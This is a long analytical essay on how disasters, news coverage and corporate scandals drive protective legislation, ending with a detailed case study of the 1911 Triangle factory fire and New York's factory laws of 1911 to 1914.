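(The Danish figure for inputs assumes that the published value of .025 for radio news is a misprint for 0.25.)

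All 32 series have more extreme changes than a normal distribution would, and the pattern is especially strong for budgets in every country. Baumgartner and colleagues concluded that the evidence strongly supported the idea that friction rises from one stage of the policy process to the next. That conclusion is too strong for the United States. On the measure they consider more accurate, the US policy process is no more punctuated than its inputs, and statutes and presidential elections both score 0.25. Denmark and Belgium show a small rise, but the Belgian data cover only ten yearly changes. The evidence that budgets change abruptly is therefore much better than the evidence that lawmaking is more abrupt than its inputs. The evidence on lawmaking is more relevant to protective law, which consists mostly of statutes.

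Another test by Jones and colleagues is more favorable to the theory. They fitted curves to the tails of each distribution, which contain the largest changes. Among the parts of the policy process they examined this way, statutes had the longest tail for increases, ahead of executive orders and hearings. But statutes followed an exponential curve, in which very large changes are rarer than under the power law that fitted budgets. They inferred that lawmaking adapts to new information better than budgeting does.

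Increases were also more abrupt than decreases. Governments tend to enter new fields quickly and withdraw more gradually, perhaps because the people who benefit from a programme resist cuts. This is a mildly encouraging sign that protective laws may last, although a count of statutes cannot show whether officials still enforce the old ones.

### Objections and replies

Many punctuations happen without any obvious event. No disaster preceded the Social Security reform of 1950, for example. Elections do not explain most large changes either. Baumgartner and colleagues cite a 2008 study of the Queen's Speech, in which the British government announces its plans for the coming year. In that study, Peter John and Will Jennings found that only six of the 27 largest shifts in priorities came in a new government's first year. Punctuated equilibrium theory does not require a disaster for abrupt reform,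 because pressure can cross a threshold by itself, and the threshold can fall when the agenda is relatively empty. Cairney adds that researchers should not equate a punctuation with a single event, since an event may begin a process of change that lasts for years.

A more serious difficulty is that friction is only one possible source of extreme changes. Politicians copy one another, and interest groups join a cause because others have joined it. Such cascades produce the same long tails even where there is little friction. News editors can change subject much more easily than Congress can, yet news coverage is clearly punctuated. Jones and colleagues acknowledged that their method could not easily separate friction from cascades. Baumgartner and colleagues reply that all the institutions in a country face the same social problems, so differences between them must come from their design.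 This argument is reasonable for budgets but weaker for American statutes, whose L-kurtosis barely differs from that of elections.

Some evidence for friction does not rely on kurtosis. Baumgartner and colleagues report research by Jones, Heather Larsen-Price and John Wilkerson, who found that the early stages of American policymaking reflected the public's priorities better than the later stages did. This would be expected if the difficulty of reaching agreement stops many of the public's demands before they become law.

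Researchers also disagree about the measurements. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, found that budget changes in several countries followed a power law whose parameters varied with each country's institutions. Researchers often identify a power law by plotting the data on logarithmic scales and looking for a straight line. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), two of whom had worked on the 2009 paper, urged caution about this method in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*. Workman and Thomas (2024) note a continuing debate about whether L-kurtosis captures what the theory means by a punctuation. The broader result is better supported, since *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium* found the long tails in budget data to be "highly robust".

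For protective legislation, the choice of what to count is a bigger problem than the method of analysis. The American data on statutes are yearly counts of the laws Congress passes on each broad topic. Ten minor amendments therefore count for more than one landmark act, and a law that weakens protection counts the same as one that strengthens it. Percentage changes also exaggerate shifts in fields where Congress passes few laws, since a rise from one law to five is an increase of 400 per cent. Budgets are a better measure because dollars are roughly comparable across fields, but many protective laws cost the government little and impose most of their costs on firms.

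Finally, the theory is weak at prediction. Baumgartner and colleagues accept that no fixed number of deaths or level of poverty will reliably trigger a response, because the threshold depends on what else is on the agenda. It may be low for a proposal linked to an existing government concern, such as the "war on terror" in the United States, and high during a war or an economic crisis. They defend the theory by comparing it to seismology, which can describe how often earthquakes of each size occur but cannot predict when the next one will happen.

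The comparison is partly fair, but it is hard to test on individual cases. Nobody can measure political pressure directly, so an analyst can always say that it must have been high when a law passed and too low when a law failed. Historians can partly avoid this problem by looking for signs of pressure from before the event, such as failed bills, hearings and commission reports. Social Security had all of these throughout the 1940s, but nobody could have used them to predict that Congress would act in 1950 and not in 1945.

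## How news coverage and blame turn an event into pressure

### Competition for news space

A disaster can add to the pressure for a law only if people hear about it. Most American network news broadcasts last half an hour, which limits how many events they can cover. In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting extensively and ignored the storm, whose victims received no relief from the US government. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks had covered an Indian storm of similar size. The US ambassador declared that storm a disaster two days later, and its victims received relief.

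*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) tested whether this happens regularly, using data on 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to 19 per cent of them, and network news covered about 10 per cent. Simply comparing covered and uncovered disasters would be misleading, because severe disasters attract both reporters and relief. The study therefore used two things that affect coverage but are unrelated to how badly the victims need help: the dates of the Olympic Games and "news pressure", the number of minutes that broadcasts gave to their top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after each disaster.

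Each extra minute of news pressure lowered the chance of coverage by about 1.6 percentage points and the chance of relief by about 1.2 points. If other news affects relief only by displacing coverage, dividing the second figure by the first gives the effect of coverage on the chance of relief, roughly 75 percentage points. With more controls, Eisensee and Strömberg estimate the effect at 68 points, with a standard error of 25, so the true effect could plausibly be as low as 20. The same calculation with the Olympics gives more than 100 points, an impossible change in a probability, which shows how rough these estimates are.

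The large effect also applies only to disasters that make the news when little else is happening. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, by contrast, was certain to receive relief whatever else was on television. Across all disasters, coverage is unlikely to raise the chance of relief by more than 16 percentage points on average. Still, a disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

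Big stories may distract officials as well as reporters. To check this, the study dropped the third of disasters with the highest news pressure in each year, on the reasoning that a slow news period does not in itself make officials more generous. The estimated effect of coverage barely changed, but it became much less precise.

Some kinds of harm consistently get less news coverage than others. The networks covered around 30 per cent of earthquakes and volcanic disasters but less than 5 per cent of droughts, epidemics and food shortages. Other things being equal, a food shortage had to kill 38,920 people to attract as much coverage as a volcanic disaster that killed one. The exact ratio is unreliable because it is based on only 38 food shortages, but the gap is enormous.

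Disaster relief is much easier to approve than a statute. For most of the period, an ambassador's declaration immediately released up to $25,000, with no vote in Congress. A single news story might be enough to prompt a declaration, while a law usually needs months of attention. Of the disasters that made the news, 85 per cent did so on only one day.

### The issue-attention cycle

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that public attention to most major domestic problems in the United States rises and falls in five stages:

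1. Before the public notices the problem, conditions are bad and some experts or interest groups may already be alarmed. Conditions are usually worse at this point than when the public becomes interested.
2. A dramatic series of events, or something else, causes "alarmed discovery". People also become enthusiastic, because they believe that society can solve the problem fairly quickly.
3. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost. It would take money and also sacrifices from large groups, often including those who benefit from the arrangements that cause the harm. Drivers contribute to smog, for example, but they value their cars.
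4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, bored or uncomfortable thinking about the problem. Another issue is usually attracting attention by then.
5. The problem enters a long period of low attention with occasional revivals. Agencies and programmes that the government created during the period of enthusiasm almost always survive.

Downs expected this cycle when a problem harms a minority, usually less than 15 per cent of the population, while a majority or a powerful minority benefits from the arrangements that cause it. The problem itself must also lack exciting qualities, or have lost them. Many of the harms that protective laws address fit this description. Reformers therefore have their best chance while the public is alarmed and has not yet worked out the cost, but a law passed then may promise more than people will later pay for.

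Downs based the cycle on his impressions of the environmental movement and did not measure it. Peters and Hogwood looked for it in the 2,071 times the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982 (*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, 1985). Almost every policy field had a clear peak decade. They reported that activity averaged 66 per cent higher after the peak than before it, which would support Downs's view that a burst of attention has lasting effects.

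This result is weaker than it looks because the data for the "1930s" cover less than seven years, while those for the "1970s" run until mid-1982, which favours the later period. For defence, international affairs and welfare, the published counts show more activity per year after the peak, but for housing and transport they show less. Reorganising an agency is also a poor measure of protection, since a government can rename an office without increasing inspections.

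### Causal stories

Attention leads to demands for a law only if people believe a law could have prevented the harm. Deborah Stone's article *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, in Political Science Quarterly (1989), is the standard explanation of how they come to believe this. A causal story is an account of who or what caused a harm, and therefore who must fix it. Stone distinguished four kinds, based on whether people acted deliberately and whether anyone intended the result.

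| | Somebody intended the result | Nobody intended the result |
|---|---|---|
| **People acted deliberately** | Intention: a company knowingly sells a dangerous product | Negligence: a company cuts maintenance to save money and a boiler explodes |
| **Nobody directed the action at the time** | Hidden design: clerks apply a literacy test that its authors wrote to keep one group from voting | Accident: a hurricane destroys a town |

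(Stone's own terms for negligence and hidden design are "inadvertent" and "mechanical" causes.)

An accident calls for sympathy and relief. If a harm was intentional, the obvious response is to punish whoever did it, often under existing laws. Negligence makes a much better case for protective legislation, because other firms face the same temptation to save money and a common standard can restrain all of them. If the harm was deliberately built into the rules, the response is to change the rules themselves, but this hidden design is difficult to prove because the people carrying out the rules may have done nothing wrong.

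The facts of an event rarely settle which story about its cause people accept. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter, lists fires among the accidents that are nobody's fault, but a fire becomes a case of negligence once investigators find that the owner ignored a warning. The chapter uses companies that put profit ahead of pollution control as its example of intention, though a company's lawyers would probably call the pollution an unforeseen side effect.

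The accused therefore have good reason to call the event an accident. If the evidence of wrongdoing is too strong for that, the next best defence is to blame a few individuals, because a court can punish them while the industry's rules stay the same. In October 2015 the head of Volkswagen's American business told Congress that a couple of software engineers were responsible for the software that cheated emissions tests. The company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. Reformers, by contrast, have to argue that the culprit did what the rules allowed or what competitors were also doing.

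### How scandals activate latent opinion

In *Billionaire Backlash* (2026), the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee argue that corporate scandals are one of the few things that can defeat business lobbying. Voters in many countries already want tighter control of large companies, but they usually don't act on this opinion. Culpepper said in a Democracy Paradox interview, *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy* (2026), that more prominent issues, such as immigration and tax, crowd it out. A scandal focuses attention on controlling large companies and helps people combine scattered complaints into a view they could not have expressed before.

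California Review of Books' *Billionaire Backlash* lists three requirements of the theory: emotion (above all anger), information clear enough for people to see that someone is being harmed, and some latent opinion. When all three are present, legislators who side with business risk angering voters who normally pay no attention. A policy entrepreneur, rather than the public, supplies the details of the law, as in Kingdon's model.

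The best evidence that scandals change what voters want comes from experiments that show news stories to randomly chosen respondents and compare their answers with those of other respondents. Culpepper, Jung and Lee surveyed 27,673 people in six countries for *Banklash* (2024), work that The Journalist's Resource dates to 2019 and 2020. The results largely supported the hypothesis that news about bank scandals increases support for financial regulation. In an earlier summary, Culpepper (2021) reported that the most consistent effects came from stories linking a scandal to political capture, meaning business control over the politicians who are supposed to regulate it.

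According to a project report on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, the stories had this effect at least partly by making people angry. This finding is less secure than the main one because researchers can randomly assign who reads a story but not who gets angry about it, and people who anger easily at banks may also be easier to persuade.

Australia provides further evidence that regulation need not divide voters by party. Its government set up a Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, after a series of banking scandals in 2017. Culpepper and Lee's *Media Frames, Partisan Identification and the Australian Banking Scandal* reports a 2018 survey of Australians that found no significant relationship between party identification and views on financial regulation. Those views were also clearly distinct from positions on redistribution, where left and right do disagree.

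None of these experiments tests whether legislators feel the pressure. For that, Culpepper and Lee rely on cases.

### Goldman Sachs and the Dodd-Frank Act

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was the largest reform of American finance since the Great Depression. The financial crisis of 2008 created the demand for it, but in April 2010 the bill was stuck in the Senate. Republicans were using the filibuster, a tactic for blocking a vote, to extract concessions. On 27 April Senator Carl Levin questioned executives of the investment bank Goldman Sachs for 11 hours. He read out internal emails in which employees disparaged investments that the bank was selling to its clients. When Levin asked the chief financial officer how he felt about the emails, he replied, "I think that's very unfortunate to have on email."

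According to Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026), a review of the book, the filibuster collapsed almost overnight and the bill became law within three months. Culpepper and Lee maintain that nobody in Congress had changed their mind about the bill's substance, but that opposing it had become more damaging for Republicans.

The hearing also changed the story of what caused the crisis. Many banks, regulators and borrowers had been involved, and almost any of them could blame the others. *The Art of the Shitty Deal*, Culpepper and Lee's article on the same episode, shows that the hearings gave American media a clear story about how Goldman had made money during the crisis, with its chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, as the face of finance. A single villain can make reform less likely if people think that removing the villain solves the problem. But here the villain was a leading bank, and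 a bill to regulate its whole industry was already before the Senate.

The timing strongly suggests that the scandal mattered, but it cannot separate the hearing's effect from other causes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, had sued Goldman for fraud on 16 April, so the bank was already in the news. Republicans may also have planned to let the debate begin once they had won all the concessions they could.

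### Edward Snowden and the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), now the European Union's main privacy law, was in similar trouble in June 2013. Viviane Reding, the EU's justice commissioner, had proposed it almost 18 months earlier, and technology companies had lobbied hard against it. On 2 June Jan Philipp Albrecht, who was steering the bill through the European Parliament, complained that it had drawn more than 3,000 amendments. He said 80 per cent of them came from sources outside the EU, mainly in Silicon Valley.

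Four days later, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, about the agency's access to people's data through technology companies. According to Prospect, Reding immediately promoted her bill as Europe's answer to the scandal. In March 2014, only ten members of the European Parliament voted against it.

This is coupling in Kingdon's sense, though the solution fit the problem only loosely. The leaks were about surveillance by a foreign intelligence agency, while the GDPR mainly governs how companies and public bodies handle personal data. The technology companies' involvement connected the two. National governments agreed their negotiating position only in June 2015, and the EU adopted the final text in April 2016, almost three years after the first leak. The scandal probably saved the bill in Parliament, but the initial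 outrage cannot have been enough to get it adopted.

### Why the Exxon and FTX scandals failed

In 2015 the news organisation Inside Climate News revealed that scientists at the oil company Exxon had built sophisticated models of global warming as early as the late 1970s and had briefed senior managers. The company then spent decades casting doubt on climate science. Much like the Goldman case, the scandal had a powerful villain and documents proving concealment, yet Culpepper and Lee see no effect on American climate policy.

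They explain the difference by distinguishing hard issues from easy ones. A hard issue requires voters to work out how a policy relates to their interests. Most Americans in 2010 knew too little about financial regulation to have a firm opinion, and they were aware of this, so they were open to persuasion. On an easy issue, people already feel sure of their position. By 2015 most Americans had decided what they thought about climate change, and news about Exxon gave them little reason to reconsider.

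Culpepper and Lee support this with a 2023 survey of 36,000 people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Americans held typical views on climate change but were unusually certain that they understood the issue well enough to have an opinion. Because the survey took place eight years after the revelations, it is only indirect evidence of how certain people were in 2015.

The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, is harder for the theory to explain. Cryptocurrency regulation is at least as technical as banking regulation, so voters should have been open to persuasion when FTX failed in 2022. Instead, they interpreted the scandal through beliefs they already had. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent donor to the Democrats. Republicans tended to see him as a single bad actor, while Democrats were more likely to blame the system that had let him operate.

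In a survey soon after FTX collapsed, 31 per cent of Democrats and 14 per cent of Republicans agreed that a lack of regulation had caused the collapse. The gap was wider among people who first heard the news from a source on their own side, with 42 per cent of Democrats who had a left-leaning source agreeing, against 12 per cent of Republicans who had a right-leaning one. Culpepper and Lee regard this as a failure to reach a shared interpretation. But most Democrats did not blame a lack of regulation either, so partisan division can't be the whole explanation. It was easy to believe that one dishonest man, Sam Bankman-Fried, was responsible, and existing law could deal with him. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023.

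The distinction between hard and easy issues therefore needs a second condition, that the scandal does not favour one party. Researchers also need a way to measure how hard an issue is before the scandal breaks. Otherwise they could call an issue hard whenever a reform passed and easy whenever it failed.

### Whether scandals still produce a shared story

Prospect's review objects that this process may no longer work. The most convincing cases in Culpepper and Lee's book are at least ten years old, and since then the media have fragmented further, partisan identities have hardened and deliberate disinformation has spread. Culpepper and Lee accept that political scandals have largely lost their power to create a shared understanding, and the review asks why corporate scandals should be immune. Karpf, in *Book review billionaire backlash*, adds that scandals need outlets that reach a mass audience,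 and that very rich people have bought many of them. He points to David Ellison's control of CBS, which broadcasts the investigative programme *60 Minutes*.

The bank experiments cannot test this objection, because researchers decided what each respondent would read. Outside an experiment, one voter may see a detailed report on a scandal while another sees an attack on the journalists or nothing at all. The FTX survey is closer to real conditions and gives the objection some support, but people choose their own news sources, so Republicans who watch Fox News may have been less favourable to regulation before they started watching.

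Culpepper replied in his interview with Democracy Paradox that corporate scandals are one of the few subjects that left-wing and right-wing media still cover in much the same way. He conceded that concentrated ownership of the media is a hard problem. At least one more recent case also supports him. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent, and California passed a strict privacy law that June. Campaigners had promoted a ballot measure on privacy since the previous year, so the legislature had a proposal to work from. Facebook was also a less partisan target than Bankman-Fried, since politicians in both parties already had complaints about it.

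## The Triangle fire and New York's factory laws of 1911 to 1914

When a fire killed 146 people at a Manhattan clothing factory on 25 March 1911, New York's reformers had plenty of evidence that factories were dangerous but, unlike California's privacy campaigners, had no general proposal ready. They had to write most of the new laws over the next three years, much longer than public anger about a single event usually lasts.

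### What failed at the Triangle factory

The Triangle Waist Company made shirtwaists, a type of women's blouse, on the top three floors of the ten-storey Asch Building. The fire started on the eighth floor near closing time on a Saturday and spread quickly through bins of cloth scraps. Somebody telephoned a warning to the tenth-floor offices, but nobody warned the ninth floor, where most of the victims worked. One of the two stairway doors there was locked, which was already illegal. The only outside fire escape collapsed under the people on it. The fire department's ladders reached no higher than the seventh floor, and dozens of workers jumped. The U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census* gives the death toll as 146, including 123 women and girls.

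The *Preliminary Report of the Factory Investigating Commission* (1912) described the building as much better than hundreds of others that housed factories in New York. The building was "fireproof" in that its walls and floors would survive a fire, and they did, while almost everything inside burned. The law limited crowding only by requiring 250 cubic feet of air for each worker, so a room with a high ceiling could meet the standard even if workers had hardly any space to move between the sewing machines.

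Six city departments and the state Department of Labor shared responsibility for fire safety in factories. For example, only the police could make someone move a crate off a fire escape, but the Labor Department handled crates left in the passage leading to it.

Several of the later laws correspond to particular failures at the Triangle factory. The thresholds in the table are the ones the investigators recommended.

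| Failure in 1911 | Later rule |
|---|---|
| No fire drills | A drill every three months in factories with more than 25 people above the ground floor (1912) |
| No sprinklers, and ladders too short for the upper floors | Sprinklers in factories over seven storeys or 90 feet high, if they had wooden floors or trim and more than 200 people above the seventh floor (1912) |
| Cloth scraps on the floor, smoking and open gas jets | Fireproof bins, regular removal of waste, covers for gas jets and a ban on smoking (1912) |
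| No warning on the ninth floor | Fire alarm signals (1913) |
| Blocked exits and crowded workrooms | Standards for exits and fire escapes, and limits on the number of occupants (1913) |

The sprinkler rule applied only to buildings above roughly the height that fire ladders could reach. John Kenlon, the city's fire chief, told the investigators he believed sprinklers would have saved everyone in the Asch Building. But the rule was based on a fire in a tall building and did not protect people in low ones. In July 1913, 31 people died in a fire at a four-storey clothing factory in Binghamton, New York.

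### Warnings before the fire

In November 1909 more than 20,000 shirtwaist makers, most of them young immigrant women, went on strike in New York. Triangle had helped provoke the strike by locking out union supporters that autumn. By February 1910 most firms had settled. Triangle improved pay and hours but refused to recognise the union, and its workers' complaints about locked doors and poor fire escapes remained unresolved. The strike brought garment workers together with wealthy supporters in the Women's Trade Union League, who became useful allies in 1911.

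The settlement of the 1910 cloakmakers' strike created a Joint Board of Sanitary Control, directed by George Price, a doctor, to inspect workshops. Blanchard (2025) reprints his findings in *1910 — Nov 26, Fire, Asch building/glass factory*, a compilation of sources on an earlier fire in Newark, New Jersey. (The title apparently gives the Newark building the name of the Triangle one by mistake.) Of roughly 1,250 shops, 491 had only one exit, 1,172 had doors that opened inwards and 23 locked their doors during the day. Only one had ever held a fire drill. The board sent the report to the city's building, fire and police departments, and its secretary sent the mayor a list of dangerous shops. A newspaper published extracts nine days before the Triangle fire.

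The Newark fire broke out on 26 November 1910 in a four-storey factory a few miles from Manhattan, across the street from a fire station. It began when a can of gasoline spilled on the third floor, where workers were assembling electric lamps, and it trapped women who were sewing underwear on the floor above. One fire escape became too hot to touch, and the bottom ladder of the other stuck. Reports from the time give 25 deaths, *November 26* (Bush, 2015) gives 26, and the Newark Public Library's *High Street Inferno Took 27 Lives but Helped Bring Reform* (1998) gives 27. A coroner's jury found that nobody was to blame, because the owner had complied with the law.

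Some New Yorkers saw the danger to their own city immediately. Edward Croker, the fire chief, warned that New York could have a fire just as deadly at any time. Francis Aymar, a law professor at New York University, wrote to the city's building department about the crowding in the Asch Building, which he could see from his classroom window. The department promised to investigate. The Women's Trade Union League sent Ida Rauh to a grand jury, whose foreman virtually dismissed her because she was not accusing any official of a crime. The city's aldermen passed a resolution by one of their members, Ralph Folks, asking whether factory workers needed more legal protection. When a reporter asked Folks after the Triangle fire what had come of the resolution, he said he didn't know and had never heard of it again.

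### Why the Newark fire led to so little

The Newark fire was well publicized. A Utah newspaper reported it the same day (Utah Digital Newspapers), and according to Bush, more than 100,000 people came to look at the ruins.

The most obvious difference is that Triangle killed almost six times as many people, in the centre of the largest city in the country. But a high death toll did not guarantee such a response. More than 350 coal miners died at Monongah, West Virginia, in December 1907, but that disaster did not affect New Yorkers in the same way.

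The state border probably mattered too. New York's legislators had no authority over a factory in Newark and did not have to answer to its victims' families. (The distance between victims and lawmakers was far greater in 2013, when the Rana Plaza building collapsed in Bangladesh on people sewing clothes for Western shops.)

People also explained the two fires differently. The Newark jury called its fire an accident. A trade journal, *Insurance Engineering*, argued from the same facts that the law had to change because it allowed such a building, but a lax law was harder to get angry about than a locked door. People could dismiss the Newark factory as an old firetrap, its floors soaked with fifty years of oil. The Asch Building was only ten years old, so its failure cast doubt on the safety of hundreds of other modern buildings.

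Finally, the Triangle workers already had organised allies. Their strike had made the company's name familiar, and the unions, the Women's Trade Union League and other reform groups could campaign immediately. Two fires are too few to show how much each of these differences contributed. The comparison is also imperfect because the Newark fire may have made Triangle harder to dismiss as a fluke. The Newark library's claim that the fire there "helped bring reform" may therefore be correct, even though that fire led to little in the four months before Triangle.

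### From the funeral march to a commission

On 2 April civic and religious leaders held a mass meeting at the Metropolitan Opera House. Rose Schneiderman, a union organiser, told the well-off audience that workers could save themselves only by building a strong movement of their own. The meeting led to a Committee on Safety, which mostly lobbied for laws instead. Frances Perkins, a 30-year-old reformer who had seen people jump from the Asch Building, later became its executive secretary.

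A funeral procession followed on 5 April. The U.S. Department of Labor's *The New York Factory Investigating Commission* reports that more than 100,000 people marched and another 400,000 watched. PBS puts the number of marchers at more than 350,000, which may include some spectators.

The committee asked the state for an investigation. A fire had badly damaged the state capitol a few days after Triangle, and the Labor Department notes that legislators were unusually ready to listen to advice on fire safety. Robert Wagner and Al Smith, the Democratic leaders in the state Senate and Assembly, introduced the bills. On 30 June the governor signed the law that created the Factory Investigating Commission.

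The commission had nine unpaid members, five of whom were legislators. Wagner was chairman and Smith vice-chairman. The governor's four appointees included Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation of Labor, and Mary Dreier of the Women's Trade Union League. The commission could compel witnesses to appear and firms to produce their books. It had only $10,000, but it could accept donations, and the Committee on Safety helped provide free offices.

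### How the commission kept the policy window open

A commission can keep a policy window open by continuing to make news while reformers draft a law. It can also let a government appear to be acting until the public loses interest. According to WorldHistory.us, many expected Wagner and Smith to bury this inquiry.

The law that created the commission made this more difficult, because it required a report to the legislature by February 1912. The commission reported on 1 March, and within a week the legislature had extended the commission's term to January 1913. Later extensions kept it going until 1915. The legislature therefore received a new set of draft bills on factory conditions every year, endorsed by two of the most powerful men in Albany.

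The commission's hearings kept the subject in the news. In its first year it held 22 hearings in seven cities and heard 222 witnesses. It hired George Price, who already knew the city's workshops, to direct the inspections, and his team of eight to ten inspectors visited 1,836 workplaces in five weeks. The investigation's paid staff included Clara Lemlich, whose speech had set off the 1909 strike. Doctors examined 800 bakers, and the commission used a questionnaire to collect suggestions on how to improve factory conditions.

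According to the *Second Report of the Factory Investigating Commission* (1913), the commission heard another 259 witnesses in 1912. Its members inspected about fifty factories themselves, and some investigators took jobs in canneries to see how workers were treated. Perkins testified and took the commissioners on factory visits. That autumn the commission sent about thirty draft bills to several thousand people, including employers, for criticism. It also let firms' lawyers cross-examine its inspectors, which made it harder to claim that it had not consulted business.

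The extra time changed what the commission recommended. In its first report, it advised against a general requirement for fire alarms inside factories because it thought a false alarm could cause a panic. A year later it recommended alarm systems, and the legislature required them.

The commission had also extended its work well beyond fire. The law of 1911 covered workers' "health and safety" in general, and the commission's lawyer, Abram Elkus, argued at the first hearing that disease and poor sanitation were greater dangers than fire. The commission explained in its first report that people notice fires because the effects are immediate, while the harm from bad air, long hours and poisons goes unseen. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2015) makes a similar point about industrial machinery, which often killed workers one at a time and so rarely made national headlines.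 The fire thus gave reformers a way to put several less noticeable harms on the agenda.

The strategy was less successful with wages. The *Third report of the Factory Investigating Commission, 1914*, included studies of pay in the confectionery and paper-box industries and of minimum-wage laws, but New York did not pass a minimum wage until 1933. Low pay had less to do with the fire, and raising wages would have cost employers far more than installing fireproof bins.

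The commissioners expected public attention to fade, as Downs later argued it usually does. By early 1912, the publicity had led several cities to begin their own factory inspections. The commission called this a "momentary or spasmodic awakening" and predicted that conditions would relapse unless the law changed.

### What the legislature passed

Mission US's *Results of the New York State Factory Investigating Commission, 1915* (2020), a teaching document, reprints the commission's own list of laws, with 8 for 1912, 20 for 1913 and 3 for 1914. The 1913 list seems incomplete, because it omits measures on elevators and foundries that the Labor Department includes among the laws passed. Kubic, drawing on David Von Drehle's book about the fire, gives 25 for that year. Using that figure raises the three-year total from 31 to 36, the number in Labor Arts' *State Response*.

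| Session | Bills proposed | Laws passed | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1912** | 15 | 8 | Fire drills, sprinklers, registration of factories, medical checks for child workers, a ban on work by women in the four weeks after childbirth |
| **1913** | 28 | 25 | Exits, alarms, ventilation, child labour, work in tenements, women's night work, reorganisation of the Labor Department |
| **1914** | Not found | 3 | Sanitation in shops, limits on the hours of women and children who worked in them |

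The figure of 15 proposals for 1912 is the least certain, since it comes only from WorldHistory.us. The Labor Department counts just 20 laws in total, possibly because it includes only those on health and safety. The legislature also passed fire laws that were not on the commission's list. In the autumn of 1911, for instance, the Sullivan-Hoey law made New York City's fire department responsible for fire safety in the city's factories.

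The busiest session came in 1913, two years after the fire, whereas one would expect a decline after 1911 if public anger were driving the votes. Party control fits the pattern better. Democrats had majorities in both houses in 1913, while Republicans held the Assembly in 1912 and 1914. But the commission also had far more bills ready in 1913 than in 1912, and by 1914 it was mainly studying wages, so party control is only part of the explanation.

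### Rules that officials could change

The commission thought the existing labour law failed partly because the legislature had tried to put every requirement into the statute. Some provisions were too rigid to suit different industries. Others required "proper" light or "adequate" ventilation without defining those words, so inspectors could not enforce them. The Labor Department was also short of money, with about $320,000 in 1912 for more than 40,000 factories and its other work. It inspected some factories less than once a year.

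In 1913 the legislature reorganised the department and created an Industrial Board with the power to make detailed rules. The commission had proposed a board of the state's labour commissioner and four other members, and wanted these four to be a representative of workers, a representative of employers, a woman and a scientist. The board would write the rules and the labour commissioner would enforce them, whereas in Wisconsin a single commission did both.

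The board may have been the most durable part of the reform. Its members could set a standard for ventilation or a new machine without waiting for another disaster to get the legislature's attention. They could also investigate with the powers of a legislative committee, so the state no longer had to create a special commission whenever a new danger appeared. But protection now depended more on who sat on the board and how much money the department received.

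### Tammany Hall changes sides

Wagner and Smith belonged to Tammany Hall, the Democratic organisation that dominated Manhattan politics. Tammany was an unlikely ally for workers, because police and magistrates in a city where it had great influence had arrested and fined hundreds of strikers during the 1909 strike.

Tammany's leader, Charles Murphy, had good electoral reasons to let his protégés Wagner and Smith pursue reform. Irish voters had long been Tammany's base, but Jewish and Italian immigrants were a growing share of the electorate, and some were turning to the Socialists. Factory laws appealed to these voters, and Tammany gave up little by backing the laws. Both men may well have been sincere too, and people who worked with them later described the factory visits as an education. Their motives mattered less than their ability to deliver votes, which the reformers could not do alone.

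Most of the opposition came from manufacturers and property owners. Employers complained that the new code was impractical and would drive firms to other states. The Cry Wolf Project's *Triangle Fire* quotes Frank Hill of the bakers' association, who predicted in 1913 that a bill would close practically every cellar bakery in New York City within five years. Property owners objected to the cost of altering their buildings.

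The politics turned against reform in late 1913. Tammany's legislators impeached Governor William Sulzer, a supporter of the commission who had defied Murphy, and the scandal helped Republicans win back the Assembly. Employers' allies then introduced what the commission's supporters called "ripper" bills. Some would have narrowed the definition of a factory, while others would have moved enforcement from the state to local authorities. On 26 March 1915, a coalition held a public meeting to oppose them. According to the Labor Department, many of the bills passed, but Governor Charles Whitman vetoed all except one. Whitman, a Republican, had been the district attorney when the Triangle owners went on trial.

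### The owners go free

A jury acquitted the owners, Max Blanck and Isaac Harris, of manslaughter in December 1911. To convict them, it would have had to find that they knew the ninth-floor door was locked at the time of the fire. Kiger, writing for History.com, reports that they later settled lawsuits for $75 per victim, while their insurer paid them the equivalent of $400 per death. (The insurance was for property. The $400 is roughly what they received beyond their reported losses, divided by the number of dead.)

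The acquittal outraged the families, but it may have helped the case for new laws. A conviction would have let other employers claim that the problem was two bad men and that the courts had dealt with them. The commission, which was holding hearings during the trial, blamed general neglect, writing that the waste of life in industry had "simply been nobody's business". That account supported new rules for all employers, though there is no direct evidence that the verdict changed any legislator's vote.

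### How much the fire caused

New York would probably have passed some of these laws without the fire. Perkins had begun lobbying for a 54-hour limit on women's working week in 1910, and the legislature passed one for factories in 1912. The state had also enacted compulsory compensation for injured workers in 1910, but its highest court struck the law down on 24 March 1911, the day before the fire, and the state had to amend its constitution before trying again. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money, some employers had come to favour weak compensation laws because juries were starting to side with injured workers. Other states were moving in the same direction. Wisconsin created its industrial commission in 1911, and Massachusetts had already studied health conditions in its factories.

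The case that the fire made a difference is much stronger for the fire safety laws. Within four months, officials had received Price's report, Aymar's letter, Rauh's appeal and the aldermen's resolution, and none had led to a new law. After Triangle, the legislature acted within months. For the laws on sanitation and child labour, the case is somewhere in between. Reformers had wanted many of these laws for years, but the commission that investigated conditions and drafted and defended the laws would almost certainly not have existed in that form without the fire.

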